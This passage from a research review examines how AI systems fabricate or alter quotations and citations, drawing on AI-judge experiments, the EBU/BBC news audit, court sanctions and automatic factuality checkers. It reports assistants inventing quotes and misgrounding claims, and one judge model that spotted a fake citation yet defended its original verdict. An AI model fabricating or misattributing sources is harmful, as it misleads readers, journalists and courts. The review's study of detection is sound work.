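| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 99.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.9% | 86.1% | 16.8% |
| Qwen-turbo with reasoning | 95.5% | 94.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen-turbo without reasoning | 97.9% | 95.5% | 55.0% |

One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phone signals across Latin America. The first draft of the evidence for this claim was a comment from someone surprised to learn it. After three rewrites, the evidence described interviews with local astronomers on Televisión Nacional de Chile.

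The rewrites added many checkable details. The share of evidence mentioning a date or time rose from 3.8% to 43.8%, and the share naming one of five major news outlets rose from 0.8% to 26.5%. But the evidence also became more than twice as long and more consistent with known facts, so the experiment cannot show how much the invented details contributed.

The drop in accuracy probably exaggerates how easily the models are misled. The prompt asked for a judgement "based on the provided evidence", so a model that accepted a claim was partly following instructions. All the claims were false, so the test also could not penalise a model for rejecting every claim. People may do little better without searching. Two misinformation experts, who were asked not to use search engines, rated 89.5% of a sample of the evidence as at least moderately credible.

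Tests with pairs of answers more closely match how AI judges are used in place of raters. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions from *TruthfulQA* and added fabricated citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers, leaving the right ones plain. In another version, the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones hesitant. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

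| Judge | Wrong answer sounds certain | Wrong answer has fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The main results do not report the judges' accuracy on unaltered answers, so they do not directly measure the effect of the citations. However, the judges did well on questions from the same source when the wrong answers merely sounded certain, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain most of their mistakes. They also seem to have a different weakness from Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who missed more errors in assertive answers.

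Warning the AI judges about fake authority before they chose worked better than asking them to review their choice afterwards. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 mistakes, the warning corrected 62 and the review only 28. In the typical failed review, the model recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but concluded that its original judgement was unbiased and left it unchanged.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) isolates the effect of a citation better. A judge compares two answers twice, the second time after the researchers have added a fake citation to the worse one. Since nothing else has changed, a switch to the worse answer suggests that the citation influenced the judge.

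*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added lists of references to the end of models' answers and found that this did not raise their scores from an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge often called the references unnecessary and lowered the score because of them. At least some of these references were genuine, and they followed the answer instead of supporting particular sentences. A fake study cited in the middle of an argument may be more persuasive than a list at the end, but these experiments did not compare the two.

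## Invented and altered quotations in deployed systems

Researchers planted the fake evidence in those tests of AI judges, but commercial assistants also produce false quotations when people ask them ordinary questions. Some of these quotations end up in books, newspapers and court filings.

### The EBU and BBC audit

The best measurement comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a BBC-led audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?". They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

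Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. If an answer contained a direct quotation, they checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. They could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An issue was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Staff at each broadcaster then checked whether the evidence supported each rating of "significant issues".

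Direct quotations appeared in 1,053 of the answers. The percentages below come from the counts that the EBU published for each assistant.

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% | 4% |
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% | 3% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% | 2% |
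| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 55% | 5% |

The 12% is a share of answers rather than quotations. An answer with one false quotation among six counts the same as an answer whose only quotation is false, so the share of quotations that were false is unknown. About 5% of all 2,709 answers had a significant problem with a quotation. The 45% in the headline of the EBU's press release for the audit, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), covers significant problems of any kind, most often with sources.

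Some of Gemini's quotation problems may have been real quotations with bad links. Significant sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong links, appeared in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for each of the other three systems. Journalists cannot confirm a quotation against its cited source if the link is missing or leads to the wrong page, which would also explain why they chose "don't know" so often. Leaving quotations aside, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors of the four (14%, against 16–20% for the others).

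### Limits of the rating method

The broadcasters tested the free versions of the assistants. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind the models of late 2026. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier test in December 2024 to 37% in this one, but the comparison has no separate figure for quotations.

Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites removed the blocks for the test. Better access should make accurate quotation easier. However, asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in Naboulsi's experiment, and the request for particular sources may likewise have led the assistants to quote more. The audit did not test prompts without the request, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

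The journalists were also rating how the assistants used content from the journalists' own broadcasters. Of the 128 answers with significant quotation problems, 87 had at least one problem involving that content. This overlap is partly a strength, because journalists can easily check a quotation against their own archive. But the EBU had an interest in finding errors, because it wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content.

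However, the second review concentrated on problems that journalists had already flagged, so it was better suited to removing false alarms than to finding errors they had missed. They seem likely to have missed some, since they reported that working through a single answer could take hours.

Altered quotations are harder to identify in translation. An answer in Lithuanian that quotes an American politician cannot reproduce the original words, so whoever checks the quotation has to decide how far a translation can depart from them before it counts as altered.

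The EBU chose questions that audiences search for, rather than ones designed to cause mistakes. It had to set the questions well in advance, so fewer of them covered fast-moving stories, which these assistants are known to handle poorly. The 12% figure might have been higher for breaking news and lower for settled facts. The figure cannot be applied to medical or legal questions, which the audit was not designed to cover.

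### An altered quotation beside an invented one

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, distinguishes between invented quotations, real quotations with altered wording, and real quotations credited to the wrong speaker. The audit's figures combine all three.

An answer from Perplexity contained the first two faults side by side. The BBC had asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham went on strike, one of its own additional questions, so the answer is not among the 1,053. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity gave a statement by Sharon Graham, general secretary of the trade union Unite. Graham made such a statement in the BBC article that Perplexity cited, but in different words.

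| Graham's words in the BBC article | Perplexity's version |
|---|---|
| The bottom line is that | (left out) |
| our members | our members |
| can't afford to have | cannot withstand |
| savage | drastic |
| pay cuts | pay reductions |
| of up to £8,000 | of up to £8,000 |
| with no mitigation | without any compensation |

Only seven of the 14 words in Perplexity's version match Graham's, and the longest unbroken match is "of up to £8,000". The speaker, the complaint and the figure are still right. Replacing "savage" with "drastic" makes Graham sound less angry. The change from mitigation to compensation at the end matters more, because mitigation could mean other jobs or a slower transition, whereas compensation suggests a payment. A reader might conclude that the union was holding out for money.

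Below this, Perplexity quoted a council spokesperson as saying that the council had taken measures to support the employees affected. The BBC could not find these words in the cited article or anywhere else. Earlier in the answer, Perplexity had quoted the union as calling the plans an "assault on wages and working conditions", and the BBC could not find that phrase either.

The answer's conclusion was that the workers objected to pay cuts, which would take drivers from around £40,000 to £32,000, and to the loss of a role that the union linked to safety. This conclusion would be at least as well supported if Graham's real words were restored. Deleting the council's statement would not weaken it either, because the statement is not about why the strike began.

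The invented statement could affect whether a reader thinks the union's complaint was fair. Graham objects that the cuts come without compensation, and the council appears to reply that it has helped the staff concerned. The reader could take that reply as evidence against the union, although nobody is known to have made it. The invented "assault" phrase instead adds force to the union's case.

An exact-match program like the one in the debate experiments would reject all three quotations, but it would not show that one of them was a distorted version of a real statement, which a reader would need to know to correct the answer.

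### Other errors in the audit

Some altered quotations support an answer in a way the real words do not. When Radio-Canada asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the measures a "stupid trade war". According to Radio-Canada's evaluator, he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." The altered version adds "trade war", the term used in the question. The evaluator suspected that the mistake came from news reports, several of which said Trudeau had denounced a "stupid" trade war. If so, ChatGPT may have combined real material rather than inventing the phrase outright.

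In another case, Perplexity altered a quotation from the European Parliament when asked whether Türkiye is in the EU. The Parliament had said that the criteria for joining "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet". The answer is no with either wording, but the altered quotation includes a reason that the original ending did not state.

Asked whether Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, is a dictator, Gemini wrote that he "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU. The German broadcaster ZDF did not find the phrase in the cited source, and it appears to be invented. A hostile label in answer to that question could influence a reader more than the council's statement in the Birmingham answer.

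A quotation can also be accurate and still mislead. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the cited source correctly attributed the words to his economy minister. A program that checked only the wording would miss this error. Gemini used a French satirical radio segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It changed the wording slightly, but the bigger problem was that it presented a joke as a serious statement.

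In the clearest case of invented support for a false claim, ChatGPT told the BBC that regions such as Shropshire and parts of Dorset had bird flu prevention zones that required people to keep poultry indoors. A prevention zone actually covered all of England, Scotland and Wales, and the named places had no order to keep poultry indoors at the time. The BBC article that ChatGPT cited did not contain the claim. The place names make the answer look like local knowledge, and a poultry keeper elsewhere might have concluded that no restrictions applied to them.

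These examples do not show why the assistants misquoted people. The EBU cites Kalai and colleagues' argument that training and tests reward guessing, but it compared finished products, which differ in their models, search systems and instructions.

### Audits from 2026

Later audits of newer systems mostly measure something other than quotations. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou describe a test of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. They generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC News stories in six regional services and collected 12,600 answers. The questions covered details such as exact figures, locations and named sources. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 95.6% of the time.

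Chatbots taking the test pick from a list of options, so they cannot make up a quotation. The test therefore shows that current systems can often find a specific detail, but it doesn't show whether they invent details when they write freely. When Suzgun and Zou had chatbots answer without options, accuracy fell by 16–17%.

Their analysis of 1,497 wrong answers still suggests that many wrong details come from real sources. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a related source with different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry website that gave 10–12%. That figure was wrong for the question, but the chatbot didn't invent it. The exact shares depend on how three language models classified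 the errors.

Suzgun and Zou also changed one fact in some of the questions, such as by inserting a wrong attribution or a made-up detail. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19.0%, while Grok 4 still got 70.0% right. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. These results measure whether chatbots go along with a user's invention, not how often they produce their own.

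Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, studied a problem closer to misquotation, sentences that misrepresent the sources they cite. They collected answers to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, using ten models with web search. They then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with the sentences that cited them, giving each of 761,495 pairs a score from 1 to 5. In 30.6% of pairs the score was 1 or 2, which meant that the sentence misrepresented its source. Rates for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%.

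The scores apply to whole sentences, with or without quotation marks, so the 30.6% is not comparable with the EBU's 12%. Most of the failing sentences received the lowest verdict, which Seo and colleagues call "fully fabricated", meaning that the cited page does not support the claim. The claim could still be true, or come from another page the model had read, so many of these claims may be misgrounded rather than invented.

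Seo and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds because the pages they could not download were disproportionately forums, which they consider the most problematic sources. This is a good reason to expect more unsuitable sources among the missing pages, but it is less clear that models misrepresent forums more often than other websites.

They report that differences between the five companies explain 88–96% of the variation in citation quality between models, and they attribute this to the companies' search systems. But the companies also train their models differently, and the same pattern could appear if one company's training rewarded confident support more than another's.

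Several other audits tested whether chatbots repeat falsehoods already in circulation, so their results do not show how often chatbots invent quotations. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that multiple models repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims, both before and after the charity had written about them. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, but found that chatbots did surprisingly well.

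In a fourth audit, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That figure does not separate false quotations from other mistakes.

The EBU audit is the only one of these that gives a rate for quotations. Its data are from mid-2025, so the rate for late-2026 assistants is unknown.

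### Books and newspapers

Case reports show what happens to false quotations after a model produces them. They cannot show how common false quotations are, because nobody counts the books, articles and court filings in which every quotation is right. They also over-represent errors found by outsiders, since mistakes that editors catch before publication are rarely reported.

*The Future of Truth*, the book in the OECD's incident report, is unusual because its author has described how it was produced. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language, and disclosed this in the book's acknowledgements. The book then went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders challenged some of its citations.

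Five days after the book was published, Ben Mullin, a reporter at *The New York Times*, asked Rosenbaum for the source of one quotation, which the book credited to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later, the newspaper published a front-page story about invented quotations in the book. Rosenbaum eventually found 26 faulty quotations. He accepts that he was responsible for checking them.

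Rosenbaum believes that AI tools changed some quotations during editing. One of the 26 quotations was a line that the technology journalist Kara Swisher never said. The new edition quotes her correctly, so the faulty line may have been an altered version of a real statement. Rosenbaum does not say which of the 26 were altered and which were invented.

According to Rosenbaum, mistakes such as dead links and false identifiers were easy to catch, but some that read smoothly survived. Wen and colleagues similarly found that fabrications became more convincing after RLHF, but here editing could produce the effect without any change in the model. If editors remove clumsy inventions and miss polished ones, those left in the finished book will be more convincing on average than those the model produced. A published case is therefore poor evidence of how convincing a model's typical inventions are.

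Rosenbaum also wonders whether AI companies choose charming answers over true ones, and quotes ChatGPT's reply to his question about OpenAI's position on truth. That reply is weak evidence of the company's intentions, since ChatGPT can produce a plausible statement on any subject, including this one.

Newspapers have made similar mistakes. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*, reports on an article in the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* about whether water treatment or a pesticide ban is the cheaper way to secure clean drinking water. The article cited three experts. A journalist at a rival newspaper, *Information*, could not find two of them, and the third was a real researcher who had not spoken to *Berlingske*. After *Information* enquired, *Berlingske* found invented quotations, paragraphs and people in the article.

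The writer had used the newspaper's internal AI tool. *Berlingske*'s editor, Tom Jensen, said this broke the newspaper's rules, which do not allow AI to write articles and require a journalist to work through whatever the tools produce. The newspaper sent the writer home and arranged for an outside consultant to review the writer's other articles.

Journalisten's *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat citat* (2026) reports that Norway's press ethics council ruled against the online newspaper *Nettavisen* for publishing an AI-invented quotation attributed to Anja Bakken Riise, the former leader of an environmental organisation. Inventions that involve real people are probably more likely to come to light than those that involve invented experts, because real people can object to words they never said.

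An AI-generated summary can also be published as a quotation. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of newsroom errors, includes a quotation that *The New York Times* attributed to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre but that was an AI-generated summary of his views. Such a summary might describe a politician's position fairly, but putting it in quotation marks makes it a false quotation. Readers of the article cannot tell whether the tool or a journalist added the marks.

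*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) looks for AI-written quotations on a larger scale. Software flagged at least one quotation as AI-generated in 23.9% of the articles it classified as AI-generated and 3.4% of those it classified as human-written.

These percentages are not rates of invention, because a company may have used AI to write a statement that it really did issue, and the newspaper may have quoted it correctly. Only 29.3% of the articles with a flagged quotation were themselves classified as AI-generated, so many of the flagged quotations may have come from press releases or emails, or been flagged by mistake. The paper also found that many AI-generated articles contained authentic quotations, though it gives some examples of invented ones.

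### Court filings

Courts provide the best-documented examples, because judges compare quotations with the original decisions and publish the results. In *An v. Archblock* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025), a motion about discovery, the stage at which parties exchange evidence, quoted an earlier case, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*, as stating that "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." *Deutsch* is a real case, but it concerned a request for an arrest warrant. The judge could not find the sentence in *Deutsch* or in any other case from Delaware or elsewhere.

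This invention is much more useful to an argument than the council's statement about Birmingham because it is a short, general rule, exactly what the party that filed the motion needed, and is attributed to a real case. That party should have read *Deutsch*. The defendants had also told the court that the motion contained fabricated authority.

Opposing lawyers do not always notice fabricated quotations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the court itself discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) reports that the court fined him $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court. They seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court demanded an explanation. The judges published their opinion as a warning.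 Bloomberg Law's *California Appeals Court Blasts Lawyer for AI-Generated Quotes* (2025) reports that no California court had addressed the issue before.

*Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* reports that the lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then tried to check it with Claude, Gemini and Grok. The fabricated quotations still reached the court. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the court who wrote the piece, concludes that AI cannot verify AI. That is too broad, because a system that retrieves the actual decision could compare the wording. But a chatbot that judges a quotation by whether it sounds right has the same weakness as the AI judges that accepted fake citations.

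*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a court order by the Delaware judge Lori Will, describes a third case, in which the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review.

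He also filed a corrected brief, in which his main change was to remove the quotation marks. For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for a general principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, but that case is about the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the principle. Removing the marks turned a false quotation into a misgrounded claim, which a quotation-matching program would miss. The defendants' lawyers caught it by reading the cases.

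Will ruled that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check, either to a paralegal or to an AI program. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, adds that the lawyer, Richard Rollo, had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Rollo also chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to Brinsa, so unfamiliarity with AI does not explain the error. The court eventually ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

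The plaintiffs still won the dispute the brief was about. Will rejected the defendants' objections on 2 February, after both sides had told her about the false material. Finding a fabricated quotation therefore does not prove that the conclusion it supports is wrong.

Rosenbaum, Mostafavi and Rollo all used AI to improve existing text. If a model can alter or add quotations as it polishes the prose, checks made before that step don't ensure that the final quotations are accurate. Writers may still consider this use low-risk because they have already done the research. Three cases can't show how often models change quotations this way, and each relies partly on the account of a person who had reason to make the mistake look innocent.

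Such accounts can be false. Brinsa summarises a US Justice Department investigation into one of its lawyers, who had filed a document with fabricated quotations. The lawyer told the court that he had submitted a draft by mistake, and did not disclose that the errors came from an AI platform. The investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. That finding concerns what the lawyer knew when he gave his explanation. Neither it nor the wording of a filing can show whether the model represented the quotations as false when it wrote them.

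## Measuring fabricated claims automatically in long answers

Judges, journalists and opposing lawyers found those false quotations by checking sources one at a time. Programs can check thousands of claims, which makes it practical to compare models or training stages. Most split a long answer into *atomic claims*, short statements that can be checked separately, and search for evidence on each. Others ask the model the same question several times and check whether the details change, without using outside evidence.

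### The standard method

Suppose a model writes: "The Hale Clinic opened in 1921 and treated 300 patients in its first year. It was a beacon of hope. It closed because the council withdrew its grant." A typical program checks this passage in six steps.

1. It splits the text into atomic claims, in this case four.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with "the Hale Clinic".
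3. It discards claims that nobody could check, such as the one about a beacon of hope.
4. It searches an encyclopedia or the web for evidence on the other three.
5. A language model reads the evidence and labels each claim as supported or unsupported. Some programs have a separate label for claims that the evidence contradicts.
6. It combines the labels into a score. If the evidence supports the first two claims but not the third, the answer scores 2/3, or 67%.

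Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed the method on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source of evidence. Their score for an answer is its precision,

P = S/n

where n is the number of claims and S is the number that the source supports. A model's score is the average over all the answers it gives, leaving out refusals. When people did the checking, at a cost of about $4 per biography, ChatGPT scored 58.3%. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

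Min and colleagues also automated the checking, and their best programs came within two percentage points of the human scores, partly because errors cancelled out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model combined with a second statistical check, but it tended to accept unsupported claims, so its overall scores were often too high. The smaller model made more mistakes, but it wrongly rejected some claims and wrongly accepted others. A program can therefore estimate how often a model is wrong without reliably identifying which claims are wrong.

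Precision alone favours short answers. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, adds a measure of recall,

R = min(S/K, 1)

where K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full marks. The combined score is

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

or zero if the evidence supports nothing. The choice of K matters a great deal. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K set to 64 and 66.4 with K set to 178.

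SAFE uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model writes a query, reads the short extracts that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that FActScore and SAFE extract claims that are trivial or impossible to check. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text, and turned a sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Trivial truths like these raise an answer's score by making any invented claims a smaller share of the total. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims, and sets K to the median number of claims in models' answers to similar questions. Three people preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. To save money, though, Song and colleagues left out the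 SAFE step that removes irrelevant claims, which may have made SAFE look worse.

### Errors from splitting

A checker's accuracy depends on the quality of the claims it receives. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors reviewed 410 extracted claims and found that only one claim misstated the original answer, while 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VeriFact* (2025) applied a stricter test to 451 claims from SAFE and found that 12.68% were incomplete. About half of these had lost a condition. For example, if "the drug halved deaths among patients over 80" becomes "the drug halved deaths", the checker tests a claim that was not in the answer.

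Adding context to claims can make them less faithful to the original text. *TriQua* (2026) found that VeriScore's claims were the most likely to make sense alone, but that the original text supported them less often than it supported other methods' claims.

A program can also miss claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, missed claims in about 29% of the 21 answers its first author checked. In half of those cases, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so it would not have checked an invented figure near the beginning.

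### A wrong conclusion with a score of 85%

Suppose a user asks whether a new bypass reduced asthma in a town, and the model wrongly says that it did. Apart from this conclusion, the answer contains 20 claims. Seventeen are true and describe the road's route, cost and the general causes of asthma. The model invented the other three: the number of hospital admissions before the bypass opened, the number afterwards, and a study that attributes the fall to cleaner air. Only these three support the conclusion, but a perfect checker would still score the answer 17/20, or 85%.

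F1@K can score an answer with invented claims above one without any if the first is padded with true facts. With K set to 20, a model that stated only the 17 true claims and drew no conclusion would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 85% and a combined score of 92%. If the inventing model added ten more true facts about the town, the evidence would support 27 of its 30 claims, giving it a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and a combined score of 95%.

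Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions, then rewrite each answer to make its most important piece of information false. On questions with a single answer, this lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%.

Their alternative has a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, and scores only the vital ones. On the same questions, this score fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. A stricter version flags any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim. It flagged 89.5% of the falsified answers, but also 45.0% of the unaltered ones, some of which may have contained real errors. The vital-claim score worked less well on open-ended requests such as biographies, falling only from 82.7% to 75.4%, because it is less clear which facts matter most.

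In the bypass example, the answer would score 25% if the judge labelled only the three invented claims and one true claim as vital. But the judge labels claims by their importance to the question, so it might treat the study as background detail even though the answer's conclusion depends on it.

Other weighting methods have the same limitation. *Beyond Precision* (2026) rates each fact by how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives more weight to claims that appear in several strong models' answers to the same question. An invented study would probably appear in none of those answers, so *MAD-Fact* might give very little weight to the claim that matters most.

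*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports written by AI, comes closest to measuring how much a conclusion depends on each claim. Under its instructions, the checker should state what the evidence makes more or less justified, but not turn this into a score. None of these methods weights claims by how much the conclusion depends on them, and Wanner and colleagues leave open where such weights should come from.

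A simple test would be to delete every claim that failed the check and see whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. In the bypass example, none of the remaining 17 claims is about whether asthma fell. Deleting one claim at a time would work less well, because if only one of the three invented claims were removed, the other two would still support the conclusion.

### Agreement with human checkers

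Newer programs read whole documents instead of extracts from search results. The one built for *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) opens web pages and PDFs and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit. The researchers compared it with two postgraduates, who spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of judgements about whether the source supported the content.

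In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used harder claims, taken from long research reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. Their program, DeepFact-Eval, summarises the documents it finds, then generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out.

| Test | SAFE | VeriScore | Newer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the source exists (Fan and colleagues) | 94.0% | not tested | 97.0% |
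| Whether the source supports the claim (Fan and colleagues) | 81.8% | not tested | 87.9% |
| Claims in research reports (Huang and colleagues) | 55.9% | 52.5% | 83.4% |

Both older programs scored lower on the research reports than a program that accepted every claim would have, since about 60% of the claims had support. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues explain that programs relying on short extracts often label a claim as unsupported only because their search failed.

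DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2% accuracy with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. These scores may be somewhat too high, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels after seeing DeepFact-Eval's verdicts and evidence. When Huang and colleagues tested it on other datasets, they re-examined the cases where it disagreed with the existing labels. This raised its estimated accuracy on one dataset of scientific claims from 84.6% to 94.7%. But reviewing only disagreements can't uncover cases where the program and the label are both wrong.

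The human labels can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues gave specialists with PhD-level expertise a set of claims that included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists did not know which claims were the hidden tests. Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly. After three rounds of reviewing evidence from AI programs, they judged 90.9% correctly. So when a program disagrees with a single expert on difficult material, that is weak evidence that the program is wrong.

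Scores from different programs are not interchangeable. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, scored the same scientific answers with VeriScore and a version of FActScore. The two scores were only weakly correlated (r = 0.22), probably because one program searched Google and the other used survey papers. In a small comparison with experts, the automatic checks agreed only modestly with expert judgement.

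### False alarms when inventions are rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of invented claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It checks 1,000 claims, of which 30 are inventions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Sound | 48.5 | 921.5 | 970 |
| Total | 75.5 | 924.5 | 1,000 |

Only 27 of the 75.5 expected flags are correct, or about 36%. In general, the share of correct flags is

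ds/[ds + f(1 − s)]

where s is the share of claims that are invented, d is the share of inventions that the detector catches, and f is the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. If 300 of the 1,000 claims were inventions, the same detector's flags would be right 89% of the time. Results on test sets full of errors can therefore make a detector look much better than it would be on a model that rarely invents anything.

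Reducing false alarms improves the detector's precision more than catching the last few fabricated claims does. If the detector caught all 30, still only 38% of its flags would be correct. If it instead cut its false alarms to 1% of sound claims, 74% of its flags would be correct.

Even the original detector could save a lot of work. At Illingworth's rate of two minutes per claim, a person could review every claim it flagged in about two and a half hours and find 27 of the 30 invented claims, while checking all 1,000 claims would take 33 hours. But deleting every flagged claim automatically would remove more sound claims than invented ones.

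The raw number of flags is also a poor estimate of how much a model invents. Here the detector flags about 7.6% of claims, although only 3% are inventions. Researchers who know the detector's error rates can correct for this:

estimated share invented = (share flagged − f)/(d − f).

This gives the right answer, 3%, as long as d and f stay the same, but they may change. Suppose training on approval leaves the number of inventions unchanged but makes them harder to spot, so the detector catches only 70%. Its flags fall to 69.5 per 1,000 claims, and the corrected estimate falls to 2.3%. Training would wrongly appear to have reduced inventions by almost a quarter.

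*Verify with Caution* (2025) found this kind of inconsistency in existing factuality metrics, which misestimate the accuracy of different systems by different amounts. Anyone using a checker to compare models, or the same model before and after training, needs to measure the checker's errors on each one separately. The same concern applies to Naboulsi's citation judge, which missed about a fifth of fabrications in a test sample.

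### Real details that a search cannot find

When a search finds nothing, the claim may be an invention or a real detail that the search missed. In a test by Song and colleagues, people compared 320 claims with Google's search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore nevertheless counts inconclusive claims as unsupported.

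A separate label for "not found" would be more accurate, but it would group most invented studies with obscure true claims, because web pages rarely contradict a study that nobody has written about. *CompareDR* at least instructs the checker not to treat a failed search as a contradiction.

Checkers also tend to have the least evidence on the topics where models make the most mistakes. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Some of this drop could occur because obscure people have shorter Wikipedia pages, which are less likely to mention a true detail.

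Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, avoided this problem by asking 29 models about his own life. He can recognise a true detail even if no website mentions it. This gives unusually reliable labels, but only for one person's biography.

### Real sources with the wrong claim attached

A program that checks only whether a source exists will miss misgrounded claims. The citation score that Abu Ahmad and colleagues use, for example, accepts a reference if its title closely matches a record in a publication database. It does not check the authors, the year or what the paper found.

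Fan and colleagues check the source and the content separately. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

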